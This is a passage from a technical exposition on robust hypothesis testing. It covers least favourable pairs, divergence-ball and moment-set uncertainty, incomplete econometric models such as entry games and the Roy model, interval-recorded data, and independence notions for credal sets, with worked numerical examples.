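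The necessity theorem does not rule out a least favourable pair in a particular testing problem, because such a problem needs a worst-case member only for the chain of events that its likelihood ratio defines.

Augustin uses this freedom for families of distributions with a monotone likelihood ratio. A single number θ indexes the distributions in such a family, and the ratio of the density with a larger θ to the density with a smaller θ rises with x. If θ lies in one interval under the null and in a higher, separate interval under the alternative, the least favourable pair consists of the distributions at the top of the null interval and the bottom of the alternative interval.

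For normal distributions with standard deviation 1, a null mean between −0.5 and 0, and an alternative mean between 1 and 1.5, the least favourable pair is N(0,1) and N(1,1). Its likelihood ratio rises with x, so every event in the chain has the form "x exceeds c", and the probability of each rises with the mean. The classical test that rejects when x exceeds 1.645 therefore has upper size 0.05 and guaranteed power 0.26, the same as for testing N(0,1) against N(1,1). The pair remains least favourable if we enlarge each hypothesis to all distributions within its event bounds, because this leaves the upper and lower probability of every event unchanged.

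Augustin also puts neighbourhoods around such sets. With 5 per cent contamination of every normal in the two intervals, the statistician can first find the least favourable pair for the uncontaminated intervals, then the ordinary least favourable pair for the contamination neighbourhoods around its two members. This gives Huber's clipped test of N(0,1) against N(1,1), with limits 0.387 and 2.587. The method works for contamination in general, as long as the uncontaminated sets have a least favourable pair. For other neighbourhoods Augustin needs extra conditions, for instance that the two members of the pair give probability zero to the same events and that the best tests between them need no randomisation.

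### Pairs for a single level

When no pair is least favourable at every level, Augustin looks for one that is least favourable at the level in use. A pair is locally least favourable at level α if some best level-α test between its two members has upper size at most α over the null set and has its lowest power over the alternative set at the pair's alternative member. Such a test is maximin, by the same proof as before. The mixture 0.154A + 0.846B and the rival supplier form a locally least favourable pair at level 0.25, as do A and the rival supplier at level 0.4.

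Augustin proves that a locally least favourable pair exists at every level if, under both hypotheses, the lower probabilities of any increasing sequence of events converge to the lower probability of their union. This condition always holds when the set of outcomes is finite. Contamination on the real line violates it, for the same reason that it violates Huber and Strassen's limit conditions, so Augustin's result does not cover every case that Huber's does.

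On a finite set of outcomes, linear programming finds the test and the pair. The unknowns are the rejection probabilities, and each corner of the null set contributes one linear constraint on the size. If the alternative also has several corners, the programme maximises the smallest power over them. The solution gives a multiplier for each constraint, the rate at which power would rise if we relaxed it. In the example at level 0.25, allowing another 0.01 of size would add 0.0029 to the power under A's constraint and 0.0157 under B's. Divided by their sum, the multipliers are 0.154 and 0.846, the weights of the worst mixture. The method works for any set defined by finitely many limits on expectations, such as the segment, and does not require enlarging it.

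A pair that is least favourable at every threshold, such as Huber's, also works for n observations. The earlier argument for this does not apply to a locally least favourable pair, which satisfies the inequalities at only one threshold, because the product of n ratios depends on their whole distribution. Augustin knew of no way to reduce the problem for n observations to the problem for one. We can treat the whole sample as a single observation and solve a larger programme, but ten items with three possible grades already give 59,049 sequences.

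A separate literature reaches level-specific pairs through convex duality, the theory behind those prices. Sun and Ji (2019), in *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations*, trace it to a 2001 paper by Jakša Cvitanić and Ioannis Karatzas on testing one set of distributions against another, and much of its use has been in finance, in problems of hedging with limited capital. Sun and Ji themselves replace the sets by penalties. Instead of the largest E_P[φ] over a set, they limit the largest value of

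E_P[φ] − c(P),

where c(P) is a penalty for departing from what the statistician believes. A penalty of 0 inside a set and infinity outside it gives back the upper size. If the penalty is instead the relative entropy from a model, every distribution counts, but those far from the model count for less.

Sun and Ji prove that a best test exists and that it is an ordinary Neyman–Pearson test between two fixed distributions. Earlier work with penalties had applied the minimax theorem by assuming that the distributions form a compact set. Sun and Ji instead show that the tests of a given level form a compact set, which lets them assume less about the distributions. All the distributions must still have densities with respect to one common measure, so the result does not cover contamination by an arbitrary H.

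### Why the measure of distance matters

Total variation distance depends only on how much probability is moved, so within a total variation ball, a single move from the outcomes with the lowest ratios to those with the highest can give every event s > t its upper probability. Most other distances also depend on which outcomes the probability moves between, so the smallest change that makes one event more probable by a given amount is not the smallest for another event.

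Balls defined by relative entropy are the standard example. For any region A, the member of the ball that gives A the highest probability has a density equal to the assumed density times one constant inside A and a smaller constant outside it. Enlarging A changes both the constants and where they apply, so no single member can attain the upper probabilities of a whole chain of regions. The same holds for Hellinger balls, so neither kind of ball has a least favourable pair.

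Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, argues for using relative entropy when the uncertainty comes from an imperfect model rather than outliers, for example when physical reasoning supplies the densities and the statistician estimates a few parameters from data. Gül (2017), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, credits Anand Dabak and Don Johnson with the related objection that Huber's sets include distributions that give positive probability to arbitrarily extreme values, which almost never occur in many applications.

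### One observation with a relative entropy limit

Levy found the test that minimizes the worst-case probability of error for one observation and two equally probable hypotheses. The hypotheses are balls of the same radius around densities that mirror each other and have an increasing likelihood ratio L.

In Levy's main example, the assumed distributions are N(−1,1) for the null and N(1,1) for the alternative, and the balls around them have radius 0.1. The ordinary test chooses the alternative when the observation is positive and errs with probability 0.159. An opponent who can pick any distributions in the balls can raise this to 0.341 by multiplying the null density by 2.15 above zero and 0.78 below, and the alternative density by 0.78 above zero and 2.15 below. But the ordinary test is not the best response to these densities. For example, an observation of 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of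 1.82 under the assumed densities but 0.66 under the opponent's, so the statistician should choose the null.

If the statistician responds by moving the cutoff, the opponent changes the densities again. The two choices settle only when the test randomises. If the test rejects with probability δ(y), the opponent's best null density is proportional to exp(k·δ(y))·f0(y), and the best alternative density is proportional to exp(k·(1 − δ(y)))·f1(y). Their ratio is L(y)·exp(k(1 − 2δ(y))). It equals 1, so that both verdicts are equally good, when

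δ(y) = ½ · (1 + ln L(y)/k).

The test rejects with the probability this formula gives when that value is between 0 and 1. It always rejects when the value is above 1 and never rejects when it is below 0. In the example, the value is between 0 and 1 for observations from −0.608 to 0.608, and an observation of 0.3 leads to rejection with probability 0.75. The worst-case error is 0.325, so randomising reduces it by less than two percentage points.

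Levy's test is almost the reverse of Huber's. It sets the likelihood ratio to 1 in the middle, where Huber's test leaves it unchanged, and it does not limit large ratios. For an observation of 3, the ordinary ratio is 403, and the least favourable densities reduce it by a factor of 3.37, to about 120. The opponent gains the same amount from every observation that leads to rejection, however extreme, so it has no reason to concentrate probability in the far tail.

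Gül reports that the same kind of test is best for a single observation when the balls are defined by any α-divergence. This family of distances includes relative entropy as a limit and, at α = 1/2, a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. (This α is not the level of a test.) The result allows any prior probabilities for the hypotheses and does not require Levy's symmetry assumption.

These tests are optimal only for a single observation. In the middle range the ratio is always 1, so the decision depends on the randomisation. Multiplying the ratios from several observations loses the information in the randomisation, so the product does not give a minimax test for a larger sample.

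### Large samples

With many observations, Gül looks for the test whose worst-case error probability falls fastest. For two fixed densities g0 and g1, the error probability of the best test shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where ρ is the smallest value over u between 0 and 1 of

D_u = ∫ g1(y)^u · g0(y)^(1−u) dy.

This integral, the u-affinity, measures how much the densities overlap. For N(−1,1) and N(1,1), its minimum over u is 0.607, at u = 1/2. For sets of distributions, the least favourable densities are the pair whose minimum u-affinity is largest. Gül proves that such a pair exists and derives equations for it when the balls are defined by relative entropy, α-divergences or a symmetric version of them.

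The resulting test also has error bounds that hold for every sample size n. Let s be the ratio of the least favourable densities. Because these densities have the greatest overlap at the chosen u, no member of a convex null set gives s^u an expectation above ρ. If the test rejects when the product of the n ratios is at least 1, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a false rejection by ρⁿ. The same argument bounds the probability of a miss. The test is optimal only in the rate at which its worst-case error declines with n, so another test may have a smaller worst-case error at a given sample size.

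For Hellinger balls in a symmetric problem, the equations have a simple solution. If L is the ordinary ratio, the robust ratio s satisfies

√s = (1 + m√L) / (m + √L),

where m is greater than 1 and falls as the balls grow. The robust ratio therefore always lies between 1/m² and m², which makes it a smooth version of Huber's clipping. For N(−1,1) and N(1,1) with radius 0.1 on Gül's scale, m is 2.88 and the limits are 0.12 and 8.3. An observation of 3, with its ordinary ratio of 403, now counts as 6.6. The value of ρ rises from 0.607 to 0.891, and after 20 observations each error probability is at most 0.10.

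Large ratios shrink here because, in a long sample, the opponent causes more false rejections by shifting the null density towards observations with very large ratios, as in Huber's problem. With relative entropy balls, Gül's least favourable null density is proportional to f0 multiplied by the exponential of a constant times s^u, so it rises most, relative to f0, where the ratio is highest. For the two normals, the robust ratio grows roughly like the square of the observation, whereas the ordinary ratio grows exponentially. In Gül's simulations, a smaller α gives a flatter ratio that more closely resembles Huber's.

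Gül separately treats the case in which the statistician only needs the size to tend to zero, however slowly, and wants the miss probability to fall as fast as possible. The rate is then the relative entropy of the null density from the alternative density, so the least favourable pair minimises it. An earlier test by Dabak and Johnson minimises a different quantity. Gül finds that the test is not minimax in this sense, although it has an optimality property for the expected sample size in sequential testing.

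*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Gül's companion paper, also from February 2026, connects these results to Huber's. A least favourable pair minimises every f-divergence, so it has the largest u-affinity at every u and therefore also solves the large-sample problem. When the large-sample solution is unique, as it is for disjoint sets under mild conditions, it is the only candidate for a pair that works at every sample size.

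This gives a way to find pairs, which Huber had to guess. The statistician solves the large-sample problem for two values of u. If the solutions differ, no pair works for every sample size. If they are the same, the size and power inequalities still need checking. For total variation balls, the solution does not depend on u and gives Huber's clipped ratio. According to the paper, for two normals two standard deviations apart, total variation balls of radius 0.089 give the same clipping limits as 10 per cent contamination.

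### Sets built around data

All the sets so far start from an assumed density. If the statistician has only training samples from each hypothesis, the obvious centre is the distribution that gives equal probability to each observed value. A relative-entropy ball around this centre excludes every distribution that gives probability to an unobserved value, because its relative entropy is infinite. With continuous data, the true distribution therefore lies outside every ball.

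*Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (Magesh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes three distances that avoid this problem. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a distribution can be close to the sample without sharing any values with it. For Wasserstein balls, the proposed test uses a worst-case pair that puts all its probability on the observed training values. The Sinkhorn distance adds to the Wasserstein distance a term that spreads the probability out, and the corresponding method minimises a smoothed approximation of the worst-case error. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the expectations of a large class of smooth functions, defined by a kernel (a measure of similarity between two points). For this distance there is a workable approximation when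 the hypotheses have prior probabilities, and an asymptotically optimal test when the statistician limits false rejections.

Magesh and colleagues note that the papers on these methods evaluated the tests by experiment and gave no guarantee on the worst-case error over the sets. Such a guarantee is plausibly hard to give because no single pair of distributions is least favorable at every threshold. In a Wasserstein ball, for instance, the most efficient way to make a region more probable is to move points that lie just outside it. A larger region requires moving different points, and the ball's radius may not allow both moves.

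### Moment sets

Magesh and colleagues instead define their sets by limiting how far certain expectations, such as the mean or the mean square, may lie from their values in the training sample. These sets are easier to compute with, and sample averages approach their true values faster than the empirical distribution approaches the true distribution in the Wasserstein distance or the maximum mean discrepancy.

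A single constraint on the mean can rule out a least favourable pair. In one counterexample, the observation is 0, 1 or 2. The null is the single distribution (0.45, 0.25, 0.30), whose mean is 0.85, and the alternative is every distribution with a mean of at least 0.9. Suppose some Q1 in the alternative were least favourable. It would have to give the outcome or outcomes with the highest likelihood ratio their lower probability, which is the smallest probability they can have under the alternative. For any single outcome this is 0, because some distribution with a mean of at least 0.9 gives that outcome probability 0. But an outcome with probability 0 under Q1 has a likelihood ratio of 0, which cannot be the highest.

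There is still no least favourable pair even if the likelihood ratio is equal at two or more outcomes. The events "0 or 1" and "0 or 2" also have lower probability 0. The event "1 or 2" has lower probability 0.45, and dividing this between the two outcomes so that their likelihood ratios are equal gives a distribution with mean 0.70, which is not in the alternative. If all three ratios were equal, Q1 would be the null distribution itself.

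For one observation with finitely many outcomes, a linear programme still finds the test with the smallest worst-case error, and Magesh and colleagues' version works for any number of hypotheses. In the counterexample, with both errors weighted equally, one such test rejects with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 when the observation is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Its overall rejection probability is half the mean of the observation, so its upper size is 0.425 and its guaranteed power is 0.45. The difference between them is 0.025, and no test can achieve a larger one because 0.025 is also the total variation distance from the null to the nearest alternative, (0.425, 0.25, 0.325).

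Gül studied large-sample tests for moment sets, which limit the mean and the average square under each hypothesis. The least favourable densities changed with u in the numerical solution, which implies that no single pair is least favourable at every sample size. The statistician can still compute the large-sample test by solving a convex optimisation problem for each value of u on a grid.

With continuous data, the one-observation problem has infinitely many unknowns. Magesh and colleagues replace the sample space with a grid and widen the limits on the expectations slightly to allow for rounding. The worst-case error of the grid problem is never below the true minimum and exceeds it by at most a constant times the grid spacing. They then smooth the solution to extend it between grid points, and prove a bound on the worst-case error of the resulting test. The main practical obstacle is the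 size of the grid, because a spacing of one tenth needs 10 points for one variable and a million for six.

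## Models and data that yield sets of outcomes

Economists call a model incomplete if it predicts only a set of possible outcomes. When the number of outcomes is finite, hypotheses from incomplete models, unlike moment sets, always have a least favourable pair, because their lower probabilities are belief functions. Repeated observations are harder because the model does not specify how the outcomes depend on one another.

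### The entry game

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. Firm 1 earns u1 if it enters alone and u1 + θ1 if firm 2 also enters, where θ1 is zero or negative. Firm 2 earns u2 and u2 + θ2 in the same two cases. The firms know u1 and u2, but the statistician knows only that they are independent standard normal variables, and she sees only who enters. The theory predicts an equilibrium, a pair of decisions in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own decision.

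Suppose θ1 and θ2 are both −0.5. Whatever the other firm does, a firm stays out if its u is below 0 and enters if its u is above 0.5. If its u is between 0 and 0.5, it enters only if the other stays out. When both firms are in this middle range, "only firm 1 enters" and "only firm 2 enters" are both equilibria, and the theory does not determine which one occurs.

| Predicted set of outcomes | Probability |
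|---|---|
| No firm enters | 0.250 |
| Both firms enter | 0.095 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 0.309 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 0.309 |
| Either firm enters alone | 0.037 |

The prediction is therefore a random set, and the unknown selection mechanism divides the remaining probability of 0.037 between the two firms. The lower probability of an event is the probability that the predicted set lies inside it, and the upper probability is the probability that the predicted set shares at least one outcome with it. The probability that only firm 1 enters is between 0.309 and 0.346. The probability that exactly one firm enters is 0.655 under every selection mechanism, because both outcomes in the ambiguous set belong to that event.

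Such a lower probability L(A), the probability that the set of outcomes lies inside A, is two-monotone. A set that lies inside A or inside B also lies inside A∪B, and it lies inside both exactly when it lies inside A∩B, so L(A∪B) is at least L(A) + L(B) − L(A∩B). Incomplete models also meet the Huber–Strassen theorem's other main requirement, that the model include every distribution within the bounds, because some selection mechanism produces each of them.

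### Testing for interaction

Kaido and Zhang test the null hypothesis that neither firm's entry affects the other, so that θ = (0, 0). Under this null, the ambiguous region disappears and each of the four outcomes has probability 0.25. Under the alternative θ = (−0.5, −0.5), the worst case depends only on how a probability of 0.655 is divided between the two monopolies. An unequal division would move one monopoly's probability further from its value under the null, so the worst case is an equal division.

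| | No entry | Both enter | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case alternative | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

With one market and level 0.05, the maximin test rejects with probability 0.10 when exactly one firm enters. Its guaranteed power is only 0.065, so data from a single market are nearly useless for this test.

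An equal split is not always possible. If θ = (−0.2, −1.2), competition barely affects firm 1 but badly hurts firm 2. Firm 1 enters alone with probability between 0.412 and 0.442, and firm 2 with probability between 0.259 and 0.290. The worst case assigns every ambiguous market to firm 2, which makes the probabilities of the two monopolies as close to equal as the model allows. The likelihood ratios are 1.65 for firm 1 alone and 1.16 for firm 2 alone, so at level 0.05 the test rejects only when firm 1 enters alone.

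### Many markets

Suppose we observe n markets whose payoffs are independent. The selection mechanism may still make the outcomes dependent. For example, one regulator might favour firm 1 in every ambiguous market, or the winner in one market might depend on who won the last. The earlier argument for n observations relied on independent outcomes, so it does not cover this case.

Kaido and Zhang prove that the least favourable pair for n markets is the product of the pairs for single markets. Under the null, the log likelihood ratio in each market is at most the largest log ratio in the predicted set, whatever the selection mechanism does. A mechanism that always picks the outcome with the largest ratio attains this bound in every market at once. The largest ratios depend only on the payoffs, which are independent, so their sum has the same distribution as the total log ratio of n independent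 draws from Q0. The same argument with the smallest ratios shows that n independent draws from Q1 are the worst case for power.

The cutoff can therefore come from independent draws, even though the real outcomes may be dependent. We can compute it exactly, or use a normal approximation that rejects when the sum of the log ratios exceeds

nμ + 1.645 · √n · σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one log ratio under Q0. In the example they are −0.107 and 0.508. For 40 markets the cutoff is 1.02, which means that the product of the ratios must exceed about 2.8.

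In simulations, Kaido and Zhang compared this robust test with a naive one that assumes an independent fair coin toss decides the outcome in each ambiguous market. The null was θ = (−0.2, −1.2), the alternative was θ = (−1.2, −0.2), and the level was 0.05. The table gives the share of samples in which each test rejected a true null.

| How ambiguous markets are settled | Robust, 100 markets | Naive, 100 markets | Robust, 1000 markets | Naive, 1000 markets |
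|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.310 |
| A coin toss for each market | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| One coin toss for all markets | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.166 |

The naive test fails badly even though only 3 per cent of markets, about 30 in 1000, are ambiguous under this null. Assigning all of them to firm 2, instead of half, changes the difference between the numbers of the two monopolies by about 30, while the standard deviation of that difference is about 26. More data make the problem worse, because the bias grows in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n. The robust test protects against this, but as a result it rejects far less often than 5 per cent when the selection is harmless.

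### One test for a whole range of alternatives

The maximin test is designed for one value of θ under the alternative, which the statistician seldom knows. For alternatives of the form (−w, −w), Kaido and Zhang find a single test that works for every positive w. It uses only active markets, those with at least one firm, and counts how many have two. The selection mechanism can affect which firm is the monopolist, but not whether an active market has one firm or two.

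Under the null, one third of active markets have two firms. Under the alternative, the share is 4Φ(−w)²/3, where Φ(−w) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −w. For w = 0.5 this is 0.127. With 30 active markets, we expect 10 duopolies under the null and about 4 under the alternative. The exact test at level 0.05 rejects when there are 5 duopolies or fewer, and rejects with probability 0.3 when there are 6. Its power against w = 0.5 is 0.86, whatever the selection mechanism. Three quarters of markets are active, so a sample of about 40 markets is needed to get 30 active ones.

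This test is conditionally uniformly most powerful. Among tests that keep their upper size at α for each number of active markets, it has the highest guaranteed power, given that number, against every w. The best conditional test depends on the direction of the alternatives, however. If competition hurts firm 2 much more than firm 1, as in the example with θ = (−0.2, −1.2), the best conditional test instead counts the monopolies that belong to firm 1. Under the null, firm 1's share of the monopolies is one half.

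### The Roy model

The earlier example, in which people work in whichever of two sectors offers them better prospects, is the Roy model, a standard model of how people choose an occupation. Kaido and Zhang use a null under which half the population has good prospects only in sector B, one sixth only in sector A, one sixth in both, and one sixth in neither. The share of people who succeed in A is therefore between 1/6 and 1/3, depending on how many of those with good prospects in both sectors choose A.

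Under the alternative, a further w/6 of the population has good prospects only in A instead of only in B, where w is at most 3. The share who succeed in A is then at least (1 + w)/6. If w = 0.6 and everyone with two good options chooses B, this share is 0.267. The null gives the same distribution if 60 per cent of people with two good options choose A. The null can match the alternative in this way for every w up to 1, so these alternatives are not robustly testable.

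When w > 1, the two sets of distributions do not overlap. The best conditional test is based on how many of the people who succeed in either sector are in A. The expected share in A is at most 2/5 under the null and at least (1 + w)/5 under the alternative, which is 1/2 for w = 1.5.

In the simulations, the test rejected a true null 5 per cent of the time in the worst case. It almost never rejected when each person with two good options chose by a separate coin toss. When one toss decided for the whole sample, it rejected about 2.5 per cent of the time, because half the samples then got the worst case. Rejection rates also exceeded 5 per cent for some w below 1, but only under particular selection mechanisms, so a statistician who does not know the mechanism cannot count on that power.

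### Validity without optimality

Many methods for incomplete models rule out such dependence by assuming that the observed outcomes are an independent sample from one distribution. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) does so, for example. Larry Epstein, Hiroaki Kaido and Kyoungwon Seo dropped this assumption in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models* (2016). Their confidence regions, which are the sets of parameter values that a test does not reject, are valid under any selection mechanism, but only approximately, for large samples. Kaido and Zhang adopted their framework for repeated experiments.

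Two later methods work at any sample size. Kaido and Zhang (2025), in *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, test hypotheses that leave some parameters unspecified. They split the sample in two and use one half to choose a distribution that represents the alternative. For each parameter value the null allows, they find the least favourable distribution against that choice. The test statistic is the likelihood of the chosen distribution divided by the largest likelihood among the least favourable distributions, all computed on the other half of the data.

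The method rejects at level α when this ratio exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at level 0.05. The threshold is valid because the ratio's expectation is at most 1 under every selection mechanism, whichever null parameter value is true. Unlike the critical value of an ordinary likelihood ratio test, it does not rise with the number of parameters. The test loses power as a result. In the entry game with 40 markets and a fully specified alternative, the maximin test rejects at a ratio of only 2.8, and it uses all the data at once. The paper does not claim optimality and studies power only by simulation. Its main result assumes independent outcomes, although their distributions may differ across observations.

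Li and Henry (2022), in *Finite-Sample Inference in Partially Identified and Incomplete Models*, allow any dependence and also continuous outcomes. To test a parameter value, they simulate the unobserved variables and match them with the observed outcomes to minimize the total violation of the model. This minimum is the test statistic. To find the critical value, they simulate the unobserved variables repeatedly and each time choose the outcomes permitted by the model that make the statistic largest. The test therefore controls size under any selection mechanism, and its size is exactly α under some mechanism.

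Li and Henry simulated consumers who consider only some of the available products. When a common rule determined which products people considered, a method that assumes independent sampling rejected true parameter values too often. Li and Henry also prove that if the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter, then as the sample grows their test eventually rejects every false parameter value that any test with guaranteed size would eventually reject. They do not show that it has the highest guaranteed power in a given sample.

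### Data recorded as intervals

A measuring device with a bounded error is a simple example of an incomplete model. Suppose x comes from N(0,1) under the null and N(1,1) under the alternative, and the device shows a reading within 0.2 of x. We know nothing else about the error, so from a reading of 1.7 we learn only that x is between 1.5 and 1.9.

Each hypothesis now has a range of likelihoods. The density of x is between 0.066 and 0.130 under the null, and between 0.266 and 0.352 under the alternative. Combining these extremes, as in the three-outcome example, gives a ratio between 2.05 and 5.37, but this range is too wide because it uses different values of x in the two densities. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Niwitpong's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Under Interval Uncertainty* uses the same x in both, so the ratio exp(x − 1/2) lies between 2.72 and 4.06.

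If the interval from 1.5 to 1.9 were instead one of several bins fixed in advance, the record would have a single likelihood under each hypothesis, 0.038 under the null and 0.124 under the alternative. The likelihood ratio would then be 3.27.

The p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least as large as the one observed, also becomes an interval, from 0.029 (at x = 1.9) to 0.067 (at x = 1.5). Because this interval contains 0.05, we cannot tell from the record whether the exact value would have led to rejection at that level.

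Kreinovich and colleagues suggest rejecting if the whole interval for x lies above the cutoff, accepting if it all lies below, and otherwise withholding a decision. When a decision is unavoidable, they don't fix the false rejection rate, because only an interval for that rate is known. They use expected utilities instead, which require prior probabilities for the hypotheses, and replace each interval of expected utility with a weighted average of its endpoints.

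We can require the upper end of the false rejection rate to equal α, so giving up on error rates seems unnecessary. For α = 0.05, the test that rejects only when the whole interval for x is above 1.645 meets this requirement. The reading must then exceed 1.845, and the false rejection rate lies between 0.020 and 0.05, depending on the errors. This is also the maximin test. The least favourable pair is N(0.2,1) and N(0.8,1), which arise when every error shifts the reading towards the other hypothesis. The guaranteed power is 0.15, compared with 0.26 for exact data.

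This test rejects when the upper end of the interval of p-values is at most 0.05, so it rejects only if every exact value compatible with the record would have led to rejection. The upper end is a valid p-value because it is never smaller than the p-value of the exact data. The lower end is not valid, since rejecting whenever it is at most 0.05 can produce false rejections 11 per cent of the time.

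Taking more readings does not remove the imprecision, because the errors may all be in the same direction. If 100 readings average 0.3, the exact average is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the p-value is between 0.0000003 and 0.16. A test that ignored the errors would reject when the average reading exceeded 0.1645, and if every error were +0.2, it would reject a true null 64 per cent of the time. Raising the cutoff to 0.3645 protects against this. Independent measurement errors with mean zero would largely cancel out in the average.

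More accurate instruments would narrow these intervals, but not an interval of p-values that comes from the hypothesis itself. In the Roy model, suppose 50 of 100 successful people work in A. The null allows an expected share in A between 1/5 and 2/5, so the p-value is about 0.027 if everyone with two good options chooses A, and less than one in a billion if they all choose B. Here too the statistician can reject at level 0.05, because the largest p-value is below 0.05.

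## What a set claims about repeated observations

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. As the earlier example of two tosses showed, this leaves open whether the chance stays the same from toss to toss. The hypothesis could mean any of these:

- A fixed coin: one unknown chance in the range applies to every toss.
- Varying coins: the tosses are independent, but each may have its own chance in the range.
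- Adaptive coins: the chance on each toss may depend on the earlier results, provided it always stays in the range.

Let M be the credal set for one observation. With a fixed member, the hypothesis for n observations consists of the products P × P × … × P, one for each P in M. With varying members, it consists of all products P1 × P2 × … × Pn with factors in M. With adaptive members, it consists of every joint distribution in which the conditional distribution of each observation, given the earlier ones, is in M.

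The probability that two tosses agree shows the difference:

| | Probability that two tosses agree |
|---|---|
| Fixed coin | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Varying coins | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Adaptive coins | 0.40 to 0.60 |

If both tosses use the same coin, with probability θ of heads, they agree with probability θ² + (1−θ)², which is never below 0.50. Using a coin with θ = 0.4 for one toss and a coin with θ = 0.6 for the other lowers this probability to 0.48. If the second toss uses the 0.6 coin after heads and the 0.4 coin after tails, the tosses agree with probability 0.60.

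Theorists of imprecise probability call the varying case strong independence. The adaptive case corresponds to epistemic irrelevance, meaning that knowing the earlier results does not change the lower and upper probabilities for the next one. Both reduce to ordinary independence when there is a single distribution. Couso, Moral and Walley argue in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (1999) that different definitions suit different situations, and they compare six of them in *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000).

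### Fifty tosses

Suppose the alternative is that the chance of heads is between 0.7 and 0.8, and we reject the null if 50 tosses give 37 or more heads. The upper size is 0.028 and the guaranteed power is 0.33, whether the chance of heads stays fixed, varies from toss to toss or depends on earlier results.

To prove this, let p1, p2, … be the chances of heads on successive tosses. Each is at most 0.6 under the null and may depend on earlier results. We can generate toss i by drawing an independent, uniform random number Ui between 0 and 1 and recording heads if Ui is below pi. A second coin uses the same numbers but lands heads whenever Ui is below 0.6. It lands heads every time the first coin does, so its total is always at least as large, and it is said to stochastically dominate the first total. The second total is binomial with chance 0.6 and reaches 37 with probability 0.028, so the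 first reaches 37 with probability at most 0.028. A fixed coin with chance 0.6 attains this bound, and all three versions of the null allow that coin.

Under the alternative, the probability of 37 or more heads is at least 0.33, by the same comparison with a 0.7 coin. The likelihood ratio between a 0.7 coin and a 0.6 coin rises with the number of heads, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test with upper size 0.028 has higher guaranteed power. At level 0.05, the maximin test also rejects with probability 0.85 at exactly 36 heads, which raises the guaranteed power to 0.43.

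The proof works only if each toss's chance of heads stays in the range given the earlier tosses. It is not enough for the chance to be in the range when each toss is considered alone. For example, a device could produce 37 heads and 13 tails in random order with probability 30/37, and 50 tails otherwise. Each toss then has a 30/37 × 37/50 = 0.6 chance of heads, but the test rejects with probability 30/37 ≈ 0.81.

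### Tests that need a fixed coin

Counting heads works in all three cases because the 0.6 coin is the worst choice on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were. Other statistics do not have this property.

Suppose a statistician suspects that something done to the coin after toss 25 lowered its chance of heads. She rejects the null if the first 25 tosses contain at least 7 more heads than the last 25. For a fixed coin, the variance of this difference, 50θ(1−θ), is largest at θ = 0.5, where the test rejects with probability 0.032. But if the null allows varying coins, the first half may use the 0.6 coin and the second half the 0.4 coin. The expected difference is then 5, and the test rejects with probability 0.34. With 500 tosses and a cutoff of 19, the test has a size of about 0.05 for a fixed coin, but it rejects with probability above 0.99 if the coin changes from 0.6 to 0.4 halfway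 through.

A test for streaks can keep its size small when tosses are independent but not when they are adaptive. One such test divides the 50 tosses into 25 successive pairs and rejects if the two tosses agree in at least 18 pairs. For independent tosses, each pair agrees with probability at most 0.52, so the upper size is 0.034. Adaptive coins can raise the probability of agreement to 0.60 and the size to 0.15.

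| Upper size of the test | Fixed coin | Varying coins | Adaptive coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or more heads | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| First half has 7 or more extra heads | 0.032 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 18 or more pairs agree | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.15 |

### The product theorem

For general credal sets, the product of the likelihood ratios from a least favourable pair takes the place of the number of heads. Augustin defines the independent product of several credal sets by taking all products of their members and then adding every distribution within the resulting bounds on event probabilities, including some he calls "slightly dependent". By his product theorem, if Q0 and Q1 are a least favourable pair for one observation, their n-fold products are a least favourable pair for n observations. Huber and Strassen had mentioned this result in 1973, but Augustin notes that they had no clear concept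 of independence for interval probability.

The pair has to satisfy the size and power inequalities at every threshold because the threshold for one observation depends on the others. In the three-outcome example with 10 per cent contamination, the ratios are 0.35 for a, 1 for b and 2.84 for c. Suppose we take two observations and reject when the product of their ratios exceeds 1. If the first outcome is c, the second ratio must exceed 0.35, so b or c leads to rejection. If the first is b, the second ratio must exceed 1, so only c leads to rejection. If the first is a, no second outcome leads to rejection. This test has upper size 0.14 and guaranteed power 0.58. A locally least favourable pair guarantees the inequalities at only one of these thresholds.

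The proof for Huber's test treated the observations as independent, but we can also replace them one at a time, starting with the last. Given the earlier observations, the test rejects when the last ratio exceeds some threshold, so by the size inequality, replacing the last observation with an independent draw from Q0 cannot lower the rejection probability. We then do the same with the observation before it, and so on, until all n observations are draws from Q0. The power inequality gives the corresponding result for Q1.

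This version requires only that each observation, given the earlier ones, has a distribution in the set. It therefore also covers cases where the choice of distribution depends on earlier data, as with adaptive contamination in sequential tests. For incomplete models, Kaido and Zhang's theorem allows still more dependence.

### Can a physical process have only a lower probability?

So far, each toss has had a definite chance, even if nobody knows it. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, proposed that a lower probability can itself describe a physical process, without a single true distribution behind it. Fierens and Fine (2001), in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, take the whole set as the description of the process, whereas in an ordinary hypothesis that contains many distributions, only one of them is true.

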